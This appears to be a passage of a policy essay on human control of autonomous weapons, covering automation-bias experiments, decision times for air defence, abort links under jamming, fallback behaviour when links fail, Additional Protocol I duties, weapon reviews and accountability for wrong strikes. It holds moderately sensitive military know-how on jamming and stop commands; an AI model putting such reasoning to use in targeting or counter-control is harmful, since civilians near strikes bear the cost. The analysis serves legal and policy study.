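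Telling people they will be held accountable is less promising. Mosier and colleagues tried this with their pilots and found no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but that may depend more on the pilot than on anything a commander could order.

Another proposal is to display how confident the machine is. Kahn and colleagues found that cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still being tested. The label was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so paying attention to it could not have made the cadets more accurate, though Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as good calibration. In a real system, a confidence score helps only if it falls when the software is wrong, which is doubtful for a network that, like Shaya's,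 cannot answer "unknown".

Explaining the machine's reasoning has a similar weakness. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, people who could see more of how the aid worked followed its wrong advice 61% of the time, compared with 51% for those who could not. The difference was not statistically significant, so the extra information may have done no harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

A forced delay gives people time to think, which is useful if they have something informative to examine, such as a recent photograph of the building. Holbrook and colleagues cite research by Buçinca and colleagues in which making people reason more deliberately reduced overtrust in advice about healthy meals, and they suggest trying the same with decisions to kill. But time alone did not help the participants in Holbrook's study, who could look at the final picture for as long as they liked and still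 not find the answer in it. The 20 seconds per name that one officer reported from Gaza would be too short to check new evidence, although Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting, think accounts of such hasty reviews were probably wrong.

Effort matters as well as time. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI's labels and corrected fewer wrong ones when a correction took extra work. If approving a target takes one click and rejecting it requires a written report, the software's designers have made it easier to approve a wrong target than to reject it.

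Asking reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the machine's output makes them look at the evidence first, but it doesn't fully prevent them from deferring to the machine. Participants in all three identification experiments, including Holbrook's, gave their own answer first and still changed it. None of those experiments had a group that saw the advice first, so they don't show how much worse people would have done. A 2025 radiography study, *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, also recorded people's diagnoses before and after AI feedback. Accuracy rose by 13 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by only 5 when it was wrong, though students' accuracy fell by nearly 10. Even when a first judgement doesn't prevent deference, it leaves a record of it. If that record shows that a reviewer switched to the machine's answer in 95 of 100 disagreements,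 a commander can see that the reviewer is adding very little.

If two reviewers each independently catch 60% of errors, together they catch 84%. But if the second reviewer sees the first one's approval, they are no longer independent. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, a supposedly well-tested human analyst changed people's answers more often than any other adviser, including the well-tested AI. Two reviewers should therefore judge separately and, if possible, use different evidence. At Minab, a series of reviewers added little protection because they all relied on the same record.

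### From a computer screen to a battlefield

Horowitz and Kahn argued in 2023 that members of the public could stand in for soldiers because the aircraft task needs no special expertise. Their later work with Samotin weakens that argument, since cadets followed bad advice less than half as often as the public did. But soldiers under fire also differ from cadets at a computer, and some of those differences make supervision harder in combat.

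Nobody in these experiments was in danger, whereas a Patriot crew that rejects a correct missile warning may die. This gives the crew a powerful reason to accept the computer's warning and fire. Holbrook and colleagues say their task was not particularly stressful and was not meant to model military procedure. They suspect that stress would increase trust in machines, but they did not test this.

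*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (2025) describes how fatigue affected people searching for undersea threats with software that pointed out possible targets. The software did not improve detection when they were alert, but their performance with it held up when they were tired. However, fatigue made them more confident in their false alarms, so a tired operator's confidence is a poor reason to skip a second check.

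The machine's advice in laboratory experiments is also wrong far more often than most armies would tolerate. It was wrong about half the time in the aircraft experiments, while a fielded system might make one mistake in several hundred cases, and that mistake might come late in a long shift. By the arithmetic above, such rare errors should be harder to catch. An operator who supervises many weapons at once would also have less attention for each.

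Other differences favour the soldier. Trained operators know their equipment and can often call someone for more information, which Holbrook's participants could not do. The experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study made many mistakes but resisted wrong suggestions much better than the beginners did.

The percentages from these experiments should not be used to predict how many wrong strikes a particular crew would stop. But people catch more errors when they have the skill and the evidence to check the machine's answer, and this pattern is more likely to carry over because it appears in pilots, doctors and students as well as in simulated targeting. An army could measure its own rate by slipping known false targets into realistic exercises, at about the frequency of real errors, and counting how many its operators reject.

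## How much time and what equipment does an override need?

An operator who notices a mistake still needs time to stop the attack and equipment that can communicate with the weapon. For a crew defending a ship, the time left to decide is the distance at which they first see a threat divided by its speed, minus the time every other step takes.

Suppose a crew first sees a missile 30 km away. It will arrive in 100 seconds if it flies at 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, and in 33 seconds if it flies at 900. If tracking the missile and flying an interceptor to it take 25 seconds, the crew has 75 seconds to decide in the first case and 8 in the second. Tripling the missile's speed cuts the decision time by almost nine-tenths because tracking and interception still take 25 seconds.

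The 30 km also has a physical basis, because the curve of the Earth hides distant low-flying objects. A radar 25 metres above the sea can't detect a missile flying 5 metres above the waves until it is about 30 km away. A more powerful radar on the same mast would not help, but one on an aircraft would detect the missile from much farther away.

Ukraine's air defences had less time to make decisions in 2026, when Russia began launching large numbers of jet-powered attack drones. Timpul's *Noile drone rusești cu motor cu reacție copleșesc apărarea aeriană a Ucrainei*, citing a BBC analysis, counts 350 in June, 1,600 in July and 2,800 in August. One model, the Geran-5, cruises at 450 to 600 km/h, according to Adevărul's *Dronele „Shahed” se transformă în rachete*. At the higher speed, it covers 30 km in three minutes, while the older propeller-driven Shahed takes nearly ten.

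Fakti.bg's *New Russian technology poses a serious challenge for Ukraine* reports that the drones descend as they approach Kyiv to stay below some radars' view, which can leave the crew less than three minutes. If a radar first detects a drone at 10 km, the crew has 60 seconds, or 35 after subtracting the same 25 seconds for tracking and interception. Waiting is also riskier than it used to be because the jet-powered drones outpace Ukraine's interceptor drones, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russia turns to jet-powered drones, Ukraine scrambles for new interceptor tech*. An interceptor therefore has to start ahead of its target, and if the crew takes a second look, the drone may already have passed.

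ARI proposes that US law guarantee a human operator at least five seconds before an autonomous weapon attacks. It argues that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and gain little after about seven. These figures draw partly on a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. A driver can see most of what matters through the windscreen, whereas a Patriot operator may need to ask another battery about an aircraft, and a radio call alone can take more than five seconds. ARI presents five seconds as a bare minimum, and would exempt defensive systems that must respond immediately.

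ARI also states that the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had under ten seconds to act. The British inquiry, the better source, put it at about a minute. This makes the incident weaker evidence for a minimum delay, because the crew had many times ARI's five seconds and still fired.

If an interceptor has an abort function, a crew can launch early and keep checking. Suppose the interceptor flies for 15 of the 25 seconds and can be aborted until three seconds before impact. The crew facing the faster missile then has 12 more seconds after launch, for a total of 20. Launching early is reasonable when the object is probably a missile, but dangerous when it may be an airliner, because the passengers' lives would then depend on the abort working.

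### Calling off a weapon in flight

Video takes time to reach the operator, the operator takes time to react, and the command takes time to get back. The weapon's speed multiplied by the sum of these delays gives the distance it travels before it receives the command. A loitering munition diving at 70 metres per second, with half a second of link delay and one and a half seconds of reaction time, travels 140 metres. If it can then turn with twice the acceleration of gravity, it needs another two seconds to shift its path by 40 metres, so an operator can no longer divert it that far once it is within about 280 metres of the target.

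The operator also has to recognise the mistake before that point. According to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a report by the American think tank CSIS, recognition software on drones once worked at 300 metres and now works at 1 km on average in combat. A person watching the video may do better or worse than the software. An operator who could recognise a milk tanker only at 300 metres would have less than a third of a second to object, compared with ten seconds at 1 km.

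| Weapon's speed | Point of no return, with 4 seconds of delay and turning | Time to object after recognition at 1 km |
|---|---|---|
| 70 m/s (munition in a dive) | 280 m | 10 s |
| 167 m/s (jet-powered drone) | 670 m | 2 s |
| 300 m/s (missile just below the speed of sound) | 1,200 m | None |

JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* cites a survey by the legal scholar Amanda Musco Eklund, in which proposed standards range from "sufficient time" for intervention to the ability to intervene "at any point in time". Elliot Winter, who wrote the JURIST article, prefers the stricter end of that range. No munition could meet the strictest standard if it were taken literally, because each one passes a point after which no command can stop it. A rule could instead require that the operator have a minimum time to abort after seeing the weapon's final choice of target.

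Some existing weapons could meet such a rule, such as the Mini Harpy, which has a camera and an abort function. The US Navy's current Tomahawk cruise missile has a satellite link that lets controllers redirect it to a different target during a long flight. But an abort function helps only if someone doubts the target, and no published account suggests that anyone questioned the Minab strike while the Tomahawks were in the air.

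A ballistic missile's engines burn for only the first few minutes. After that, a typical warhead coasts to its target, and nobody can steer it away. The United States equips missiles for test launches with a charge that destroys them on command, but it doesn't equip its operational nuclear missiles with one. Gun shells can't be called back either, though some burst by themselves after a set time. The land-based Phalanx fires shells of this kind. Bursting them protects people on the ground from falling shells, but it doesn't protect an aircraft that the gun has mistaken for a rocket.

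### One supervisor, many weapons

Researchers who study human-robot teams use a formula called fan-out to estimate how many machines one person can supervise. It divides the time a machine can run unattended by the time each intervention takes, then adds one. If a munition can search by itself for 13 minutes and each check takes 20 seconds, one person can supervise 40 munitions (780 / 20 + 1).

The formula assumes that the munitions send alerts one after another. Suppose a convoy enters the search area and all 40 send alerts together. At 20 seconds each, the operator needs 800 seconds (more than 13 minutes) to check them all. If the munitions will hit in 100 seconds, the operator can check only five. The other 35 attack unchecked if the human is on the loop, but if the human is in the loop they wait, and the convoy may escape. Checking all 40 in time would take eight operators.

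Alerts are likely to bunch like this, because munitions with the same software react in the same way to the same convoy or decoy. Air-defence crews face a similar problem when they have to check many incoming objects. Russia said it shot down 918 Ukrainian drones overnight into 3 December 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Ukraine hits Russia with hundreds of drones* (2026). One person would need about five hours to check them at 20 seconds each, although crews in more than 20 regions shared the work.

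Better displays can shorten each check. In *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) recommend alerts that differ in several respects, such as colour, shape and sound, so that one doesn't mask another. They also recommend showing a reading alongside its past values. For example, a marathon runner's low resting pulse can keep setting off a hospital alarm until someone compares it with that patient's normal pulse. Aboard the *Vincennes*, a line on the large screen showing the airliner's altitude over the previous minute would have made its climb easy to see.

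These recommendations are based on a review of 120 articles and feedback from 21 practitioners, which doesn't prove that operators would catch more errors. Commanders could also use the time saved to assign more munitions to each operator. If a better display cuts each check to 10 seconds, the fan-out formula allows 79 munitions per person instead of 40, and an army that assigns all 79 loses most of the extra safety.

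### Jamming and the last kilometre

A jammer transmits noise on the frequency a drone uses, so the drone's receiver can't pick out the operator's commands. The noise is strongest near the end of the flight. Radio signals weaken with the square of distance, so if the operator is 10 km from the drone and an equally powerful jammer is 500 metres from it, the noise arrives 400 times stronger than the command. Hills and buildings can also block the signal as the drone descends. Because jamming acts on the receiver, an operator far from the jammer may still see a clear picture of a school bus but have no way to abort.

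Both sides in Ukraine responded by giving drones software for the last stretch of the flight. In the simplest version, an operator marks a target on the video and the software keeps the drone pointed at it, even if the target moves. The software flies the final 100 to 1,000 metres, according to Euromaidan Press' *We try anything that can kill more Russians*. CSIS estimated in March 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of successful Ukrainian drone strikes from 10–20% to 70–80%. At 15%, an army uses nearly seven drones for each success, and at 75% it often needs only one. But the success rate doesn't measure how many of the failures hit bystanders, and CSIS adds that the strikes are not very precise.

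With target locking, a person has still chosen the target. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) describes the AI in new drone variants as limited and best suited to narrow tasks such as target locking. By 2026 both Russia and Ukraine had moved beyond locking. A Janes analyst quoted in Teslova's *Ukraine using AI-powered drones to strike Russian targets deep behind front lines* (2026) says Ukraine can send hundreds of Hornet drones towards a rough area more than 100 miles away, where AI directs them onto military targets as they find them. UA.News' *Russia is using drones capable of autonomously locating targets* reports that dozens of Russian Molniya drones, which can navigate by landmarks and work without constant contact with an operator, appear in the Zaporizhzhia sector every day.

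The extra hardware for autonomous targeting is cheap. Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation of Russian autonomous weapons, explains that a computer the size of a credit card is enough to keep a drone locked on a target that an operator has picked. A drone that classifies and chooses targets itself needs a more powerful module, such as Nvidia's Jetson Orin, which costs several hundred dollars. The investigation argues that even a 25% error rate wouldn't matter to an army with enough drones. It would matter to people near the targets, because using more drones at the same error rate leads to more mistakes.

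On 6 July 2026 a Molniya drone exploded near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia and killed three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) relays the New York Times' findings. Operators had directed the drone to the station, and its software chose a target by itself on the final stretch of the flight. Developers had reportedly trained it to recognise propane tanks. The drone failed to get around a nearby building and exploded before it reached the tanks.

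This is better evidence of an autonomous attack than anyone has published for the Kargu-2 or the V2U. Investigators found no remote-control antennas on other Russian drones with the same kind of module, and read unencrypted data that included images of the terrain and the types of object the software should attack. The data are close to a mission file, though they apparently came from other drones, and the published account mentions no flight log. People sent the drone to a petrol station, and the software then seems to have failed at steering, so the deaths do not illustrate a false positive. An operator with a working link might have flown the drone around the building or called off the attack, but nobody could do either from the ground.

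In Kyiv, jamming took human operators out of Russian drone attacks. Russian operators had been piloting jet-powered Shaheds over the city through a mesh radio network, in which devices relay signals to one another. Ukraine installed equipment at hundreds of sites to cut the connection, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Flash reveals details of special operation to protect Kyiv*. Ten people died in Kyiv on 2 December 2026. That day Serhiy Beskrestnov, who advises Ukraine's president on defence technology, said Russia was now striking "at random" with autonomous guidance because jamming blocked both GPS and radio control, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *Beskrestnov*.

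Beskrestnov speaks for one side, and random hits are hard to tell from deliberate attacks on a city. But Rob Lee, an American military analyst, independently describes Russia's automatic recognition as prone to false positives and thinks nobody should use it without a human, according to OBOZ.UA's *Росія все частіше застосовує проти України ударні дрони з ШІ*. Kyiv wouldn't necessarily be safer without jamming, though, because a link to an operator protects civilians only if the operator wants to spare them.

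Armies can also resist jamming without giving up the override. A fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin cable behind it, so the operator keeps the video and controls until impact, and there is no radio signal to jam. Vivdych (2026), in *20% to 70%*, reports that these drones now make up 70% of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about a fifth. Censor.NET's *First 100,000 FPV drones delivered to troops via DOT-Chain Defence* reports that almost a third of the drones from one Ukrainian procurement system were fibre-optic. The cable adds weight, can snag or break, and limits range, so these drones can't replace a Hornet sent 100 miles. At short range, though, they weaken the claim that jamming leaves an army no alternative to autonomy.

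Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, conclude instead that because radio links are weak, commanders should stop relying on continuous control. They want commanders to delegate as they would to a junior officer, by setting a goal and limits within which the machine acts alone. This describes long-range drones realistically, and well-chosen limits reduce errors. But a junior officer who is sent to destroy a launcher and finds a school bus beside it understands that the commander would not want the attack, while a machine may not. The paper's table, which draws on earlier research, marks "mutual trust" as not applicable to machines, and shared understanding and the commander's intent as only partly applicable.

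### What a weapon does when the link fails

A drone can lose its satellite navigation, its link to the operator, or both. Without satellite navigation, it can estimate its position from the last known one using a compass, an altimeter and motion sensors, but small errors add up. A compass error of one degree puts a drone nearly 900 metres off course after 50 km, which in Kyiv could mean a different neighbourhood. Russia's Susanin system corrects such errors by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the ground. According to Fakti.bg, it works less well in bad weather or where the terrain has changed.

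Losing the operator is a separate problem, and designers have to decide in advance what the weapon should then do.

| Default without a link | Error it risks | What an enemy gains by jamming |
|---|---|---|
| Continue to the target | Hits a target that was wrong from the start or has changed | Little, except that nobody can redirect the weapon |
| Return to base | Brings an armed weapon back over friendly troops, or somewhere else if false GPS signals mislead it | The attack fails, and the route may reveal the base |
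| Loiter until the link returns | Runs out of fuel over a populated area, or attacks a poor match if its software permits | Time to hide or shoot the weapon down |
| Self-destruct | Drops debris on people below | A cheap way to destroy every such weapon in range |

According to Beskrestnov's account in Adevărul, when jamming prevents Russian drones from identifying a target, some keep searching for as long as they have fuel, while others may strike without a precise identification.

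The safest default when a drone loses contact changes during the flight. Before anyone has chosen a target, returning or loitering sacrifices only the mission. Once an operator has confirmed a launcher as the target, the drone could continue for a few seconds without contact and then break off the attack. How long it can continue depends on the surroundings. A bus travelling at 60 km/h covers about 170 metres in ten seconds, so an approval given when the road beside the launcher was empty is soon out of date.

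### Could an enemy use the stop command?

An enemy who can send a weapon's stop command can disarm it. If a drone obeyed any message in the right format, an enemy could record a genuine stop command and play it back. To prevent this, designers can make each code work only once, as they do with remote car keys. They can also give every drone different codes, so that an enemy who captures one can't use its codes to disarm the rest. But an army that needs to stop 200 munitions at once must then get a separate message to each.

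An enemy who can't forge the code can still jam the link. Jamming disables the override if the drone attacks unless it receives a stop command, but prevents the attack if the drone must keep receiving permission. Encryption doesn't solve this problem, because a jammed receiver gets no usable signal.

A stop command is harder to jam than live video. Video might take two million bits a second, while a coded stop command might need only 200 bits. Sending those 200 bits over one second at the same power puts 10,000 times as much energy into each bit, which can outweigh the nearby jammer's 400-fold advantage. The extra second moves the diving munition's point of no return 70 metres farther from the target. An operator who has lost the video can't tell that a bus has arrived, so the command is most useful when the reason to stop comes from elsewhere, such as a ceasefire or the discovery that the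 software attacks milk tankers.

Nuclear missiles are the extreme case. A common argument against fitting them with a destruct command is that an enemy who stole the codes could cancel a retaliatory strike, and so might be more willing to attack first. Without the command, nobody can recall a missile launched in error.

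## What do the laws of war require of the human?

Every munition eventually reaches a point after which nobody can stop it, and one with no radio link reaches that point at launch. Whether using such a weapon is legal depends partly on Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. Article 57(2)(b) requires attackers to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective, that it has special protection (as a hospital does), or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the treaty, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also lists the duty to cancel as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have ratified a treaty.

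### Does a duty to cancel require a way to cancel?

The argument that attackers must be able to stop a weapon in flight runs like this:

1. Attackers must cancel an attack once it becomes apparent that it would be unlawful.
2. An attack isn't over until the weapon hits, so the duty continues after launch.
3. Facts can change or come to light after launch. A school bus may stop beside the rocket launcher, or the launcher may turn out to be a milk tanker.
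4. Nobody can obey a duty to cancel without some means of cancelling, so attackers must keep one until impact.

The treaty supports most of this. Its word "suspend" suggests interrupting something already under way. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guidance on the laws of war, explains that armies can't rely only on their earlier estimates of civilian harm when conditions change.

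The duty applies only if the problem "becomes apparent" to somebody, though. The Minab strike probably never triggered it, because nobody seems to have doubted the target while the missiles were in the air. An army that removed the cameras from its drones to avoid this duty would breach two others in Article 57, which require attackers to take constant care to spare civilians and to do everything feasible to verify the target.

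The argument is weakest where it moves from a duty to a means of performing it. People are normally excused from a duty they can't perform, and having the duty doesn't mean they had to equip themselves to perform it. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, points out that some attacks, such as firing a field gun, can't be cancelled once they have begun. He quotes Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who trace the problem back to the first human who threw a rock in anger. Armies have used artillery for centuries, and nobody thinks it illegal merely because a shell can't be recalled.

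The treaty's wording leaves some room for a stricter view of the duty to cancel an attack. The treaty limits the duties to verify targets and to choose weapons carefully to what is "feasible", but doesn't use that word for the duty to cancel. A strict reader could say that the drafters left it out on purpose, though that reading would cast doubt on the legality of almost every shell fired near a road. The ICRC's statement of the customary rule does include the word, and requires each side to do everything feasible to cancel.

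Feasibility can also count against the attacker. According to the ICRC's *Precautions in attack*, it depends on factors such as the urgency of destroying the target, the weapons available, the danger to the attacker's own forces and how close civilians are. If a crew has two suitable munitions and only one has an abort function, using that one is feasible. Choosing the other near a village could breach the duty to take all feasible precautions in the choice of weapons, even though nobody could have cancelled the attack after launch.

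The comparison with artillery is also weaker for weapons that search for their own targets. A shell usually lands within a minute or two, at a place somebody chose. A source quoted by Jensen says the Harpy NG can fly for up to nine hours, and in that time an empty road can fill with refugees. The artillery precedent is good support for using a weapon that nobody can stop during its last few seconds, but not one that nobody can stop for hours.

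Jensen himself doesn't rely on it in the end. He holds that all autonomous weapons must be able to cancel or suspend an attack based on evidence they receive from outside or gather themselves, but he doesn't think a human has to do the cancelling. On his reading, a munition that detects a school bus and breaks off its dive would comply, even if no person could have stopped it.

### Must a person make the decision?

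The ICRC thinks people must judge whether an attack is lawful, partly because Article 57 addresses several duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". Jensen replies that the article requires an analysis but doesn't require a human to do it. He cites Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, who said in 2019 that human control can be a useful means of obeying the law but is not an end in itself. Tim McFarland, a legal scholar quoted by JURIST, likewise sees no rule that necessarily precludes "a degree of reliance on machines".

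Some reliance on other people and on machines is already routine. Jensen borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof, in which a fighter pilot bombs a target hidden by clouds. The pilot trusts the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system, and makes no legal assessment of his own. The example shows that the person who releases a weapon need not be the one who judges the target. But in Ekelhof's example a targeting team, including a lawyer, had already examined that particular target, whereas nobody has examined the particular radar that a Harpy finds by itself.

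Governments disagree about this too. They discuss autonomous weapons in the Group of Governmental Experts, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the group's 2026 session, records Singapore's objection to a requirement that people stay able to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore argued that this was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds. Norway replied that it was not asking for constant control, but that people must be able to apply their judgement to the weapon whenever the law requires one, such as when circumstances change.

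Singapore's example is a good reason not to demand a human veto over every incoming missile, but it has little bearing on a drone that circles for hours. As Pakistan pointed out, Norway's formula covers a commander's ability to act as well as the care he takes, which matters because he can be very careful with a weapon he has no way of stopping.

### Controlling the effects

At the GGE session, the ICRC said that people must control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, which means being able to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. It doesn't claim that the law requires constant control over the weapon. SIPRI (2023), a Swedish peace research institute, reports that states and experts seem to agree that users need at least some knowledge of how a weapon works and how it will interact with its surroundings. They disagree about whether unpredictability should be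 a ground for banning a weapon.

The ICRC bases its limits on the fact that the user doesn't know exactly what the weapon will strike, or when or where. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that the user must therefore be sure in advance that every possible strike would be lawful, across the whole area and for as long as the weapon is active, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. Nobody can assess an unlimited number of possible strikes, so the user has to limit them.

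If 100 vehicles an hour use a road, a munition that monitors it for ten minutes will detect about 17, and the crew can check beforehand what kind of traffic to expect. In nine hours it will detect about 900. If it monitors 20 such roads for nine hours, it will detect about 18,000, and the crew would have to be confident that the software would not mistake any civilian vehicle among them for a launcher.

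The ICRC (2026) wants states to restrict autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature, such as warships and military radars, which are military wherever they are and whatever they are doing. A lorry or a house becomes a military objective only through how someone uses it or intends to use it, and it can become civilian again before the weapon arrives. The ICRC also wants states to prohibit autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly, which would rule out a munition that hunts soldiers who may be surrendering. These limits wouldn't protect a civilian airport with an old military radar, so the crew would still have to keep the airport outside the search area.

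The ICRC also asks for limits on the number of attacks, the exclusion of civilians from the area, and supervision by people who can intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. It gives no maximum area or duration, because these depend on the circumstances. It says that most existing autonomous weapons already operate where there are no civilians, and that almost all have a human supervisor who can intervene.

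Existing law supports some of these proposals more firmly than others. The need to foresee and limit a weapon's effects follows quite directly from distinction and proportionality. A general ban on targeting people does not follow from them, since soldiers are lawful targets, and the ICRC is asking states to adopt this ban in a new treaty. In November 2026 states agreed to spend two years developing an international instrument but not to negotiate a binding one, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026).

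### Mines and torpedoes

States have regulated weapons that outlast human control before. Hague Convention VIII of 1907 bans unanchored contact mines at sea unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. In a current of one metre per second, a mine drifts 3.6 km in that hour, so the time limit also restricts the area of danger. The convention also requires anchored mines to become harmless if they break loose, and torpedoes to become harmless if they miss.

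Amended Protocol II to the CCW, adopted in 1996, has more detailed rules for land mines. Anti-personnel mines scattered from aircraft or fired by artillery must be designed so that at least 90% destroy themselves within 30 days. They also need a backup, typically a battery that runs down, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works after 120 days. An army can lay anti-personnel mines by hand without these features if it instead marks and fences the minefield and has soldiers watch it.

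Neither treaty requires anyone to be able to recall a weapon. A torpedo must become harmless on its own if it misses, but no one has to be able to divert it from a ship it is about to hit. The treaties are therefore better precedents for the ICRC's limits on duration and area than for a duty to keep an abort function.

A mine with a timer that destroys it on day 30 can still kill a farmer who treads on it on day one. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), an earlier edition of its paper, calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons and says armies used them with far fewer restrictions than other kinds, with unacceptable consequences. Many states banned anti-personnel mines altogether in 1997, but the United States, Russia and China never joined the treaty. A munition with good recognition software should harm fewer bystanders than a mine, but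 how many fewer depends on error rates that armies rarely publish.

### Reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether its use would be illegal in some or all circumstances. Reviewers check whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether crews can direct it at a specific military target, and whether they can limit its effects. Jensen would also have them check whether the weapon can break off an attack. Reviewers might approve a munition for use at sea but reject it for use in towns. The United States isn't bound by Article 36 but reviews its weapons under Pentagon policy.

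*Autonomous weapon systems* (2017), by Article 36, a British campaign group named after the provision, considers strengthening these reviews to check for meaningful human control. The group uses this term for enough human involvement that an attack counts as a person's act. One advantage of reviews is that many states are already legally required to carry them out. But each state reviews its own weapons and needn't publish the result, and Jensen concedes that states haven't always strictly observed the duty.

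A review also depends on realistic tests. Reviewers who tested Shaya's vehicle-recognition network only in familiar scenes, for example, would have badly misjudged how it performs in new ones. Reviewers assess a weapon's normal or expected use, so their approval is of little use to a commander who sends a munition designed for open country into a city.

Software that keeps learning during a mission is even harder to review. The German research institute GIGA (2026) distinguishes it from software that developers train beforehand and then leave unchanged. GIGA argues that learning in use makes prior review "meaningless", because the weapon that attacks is no longer the one that reviewers tested. This claim is too strong, because reviewers could refuse to approve such a weapon, or approve it only with the learning switched off. Jensen expects states to repeat the review when a weapon changes,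 which is practical for a yearly update but not for a weapon that changes every hour. Even ordinary updates create a conflict between speed and review, since the quickest way to stop a fleet from attacking milk tankers is to send out new software before anyone has fully reviewed it.

### Who answers for a wrong strike?

Suppose a munition mistakes a milk tanker for a launcher and kills the driver. GIGA sees an "accountability void", because responsibility is spread over programmers, manufacturers, commanders and operators, none of whom understands the system well enough to bear the blame. Jensen sees no gap, because Article 57 places duties on everyone who plans or decides on an attack. But a court may be unable to punish someone who breaches those duties.

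Criminal responsibility is the hardest kind to establish. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), it is a war crime to intentionally direct attacks against civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause clearly excessive civilian harm. The operator in this case meant to destroy a launcher. An honest mistake about the facts, even a careless one, is a defence if it means that the person lacked the required intent. Prosecutors would have a much better case if a recording showed the operator recognising the tanker and ignoring a working abort button. Without such a recording, the defence could cite automation bias, because people who defer to a machine often sincerely believe it. The operator's later testimony may not help much either, since the pilots in Mosier's simulator "remembered" signals that had never appeared.

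A commander can be directly guilty for giving an unlawful order, and can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. Buchan and Tsagourias (2020), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons and Command Responsibility*, divide the second kind of liability into four elements: a superior's relationship with a subordinate, what the commander knew or should have known, the duty to prevent or repress the crime, and causality. It is easier to prove that a commander should have known about a crime than to prove intent. However, a munition can't commit a crime, and if the operator lacked intent, there may be no crime that the commander failed to prevent.

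A commander's knowledge becomes easier to prove as errors accumulate. In the earlier example, a fleet made 200 attacks a day and one in twenty hit a milk tanker. If the attacks are independent, the chance of a day without a tanker strike is less than one in 25,000. A commander who has read the reports and launches the fleet again knows that it will almost certainly kill civilians, but not in which attack. A court would have to decide whether that counts as knowledge about any particular attack. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for unlawful attacks on civilians, but the Rome Statute is usually read as requiring more.

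Armies can act without proving a crime. Jensen cites Laura Dickinson, who argues that inquiries, disciplinary sanctions and reforms are especially useful for autonomous weapons because they don't require proof of intent, as criminal law does. For example, an Army board recommended a reprimand after the Patriot shootdown of the F/A-18. The drawback of these measures is that the army judges its own conduct.

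A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and Additional Protocol I requires it to pay compensation for violations where the case demands it. The driver's family wouldn't need to identify a guilty individual, so an autonomous weapon creates less of a gap here than GIGA suggests. But they would have to show a violation, and a reasonable mistake made after all feasible checks may not be one. They would also need a court that could hear the claim. States are generally immune from suits in each other's courts over military operations, and the International Court of Justice hears only disputes between states that have accepted its jurisdiction.

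The destruction of Iran Air flight 655 shows how these routes can fail even when people made the decision. No member of the *Vincennes* crew faced a court martial. Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice, and in a 1996 settlement the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranian victims without admitting liability. Some families had also sued the US government and companies that helped build Aegis, claiming it was defective. A US appeals court dismissed the case in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). It held that the government was immune for wartime combat activities, and that letting the families sue the manufacturers would undermine that immunity.

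Manufacturers are the hardest to hold liable. The ICC tries people, not companies, and an engineer who trained the software years earlier is even less likely than the operator to have intended the strike. In civil cases outside combat, American contractors have a further defence under *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 Supreme Court decision. It protects a company from design-defect claims if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the company disclosed any dangers that it knew about but the government did not. A company would lose this protection if it knew its software confused tankers with launchers and did not tell the government, but it could keep the protection if it had never tested the software on tankers and so had no known danger to disclose.

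## What do governments and AI companies require?

International law doesn't clearly settle whether a person must approve each attack, so governments have written their own rules. The best known is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, which Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued in November 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive lets the Pentagon build and use weapons that attack without anyone's approval, provided they meet certain conditions. People often say, incorrectly, that it requires a "human in the loop", a phrase that appears nowhere in the 2023 version.

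### Directive 3000.09

The main condition is that commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". They can exercise that judgment before launch. A commander who sends a munition down a military road at night, after checking that civilians don't use the road, has arguably shown enough judgment without approving any particular strike. Over a village road, the same commander might need to see each target. The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and American officials have argued that no single level of judgment suits every weapon. That is reasonable for weapons as different as Phalanx and a slow drone, but without a definition, outsiders will struggle to show that a weapon breaks the rule.

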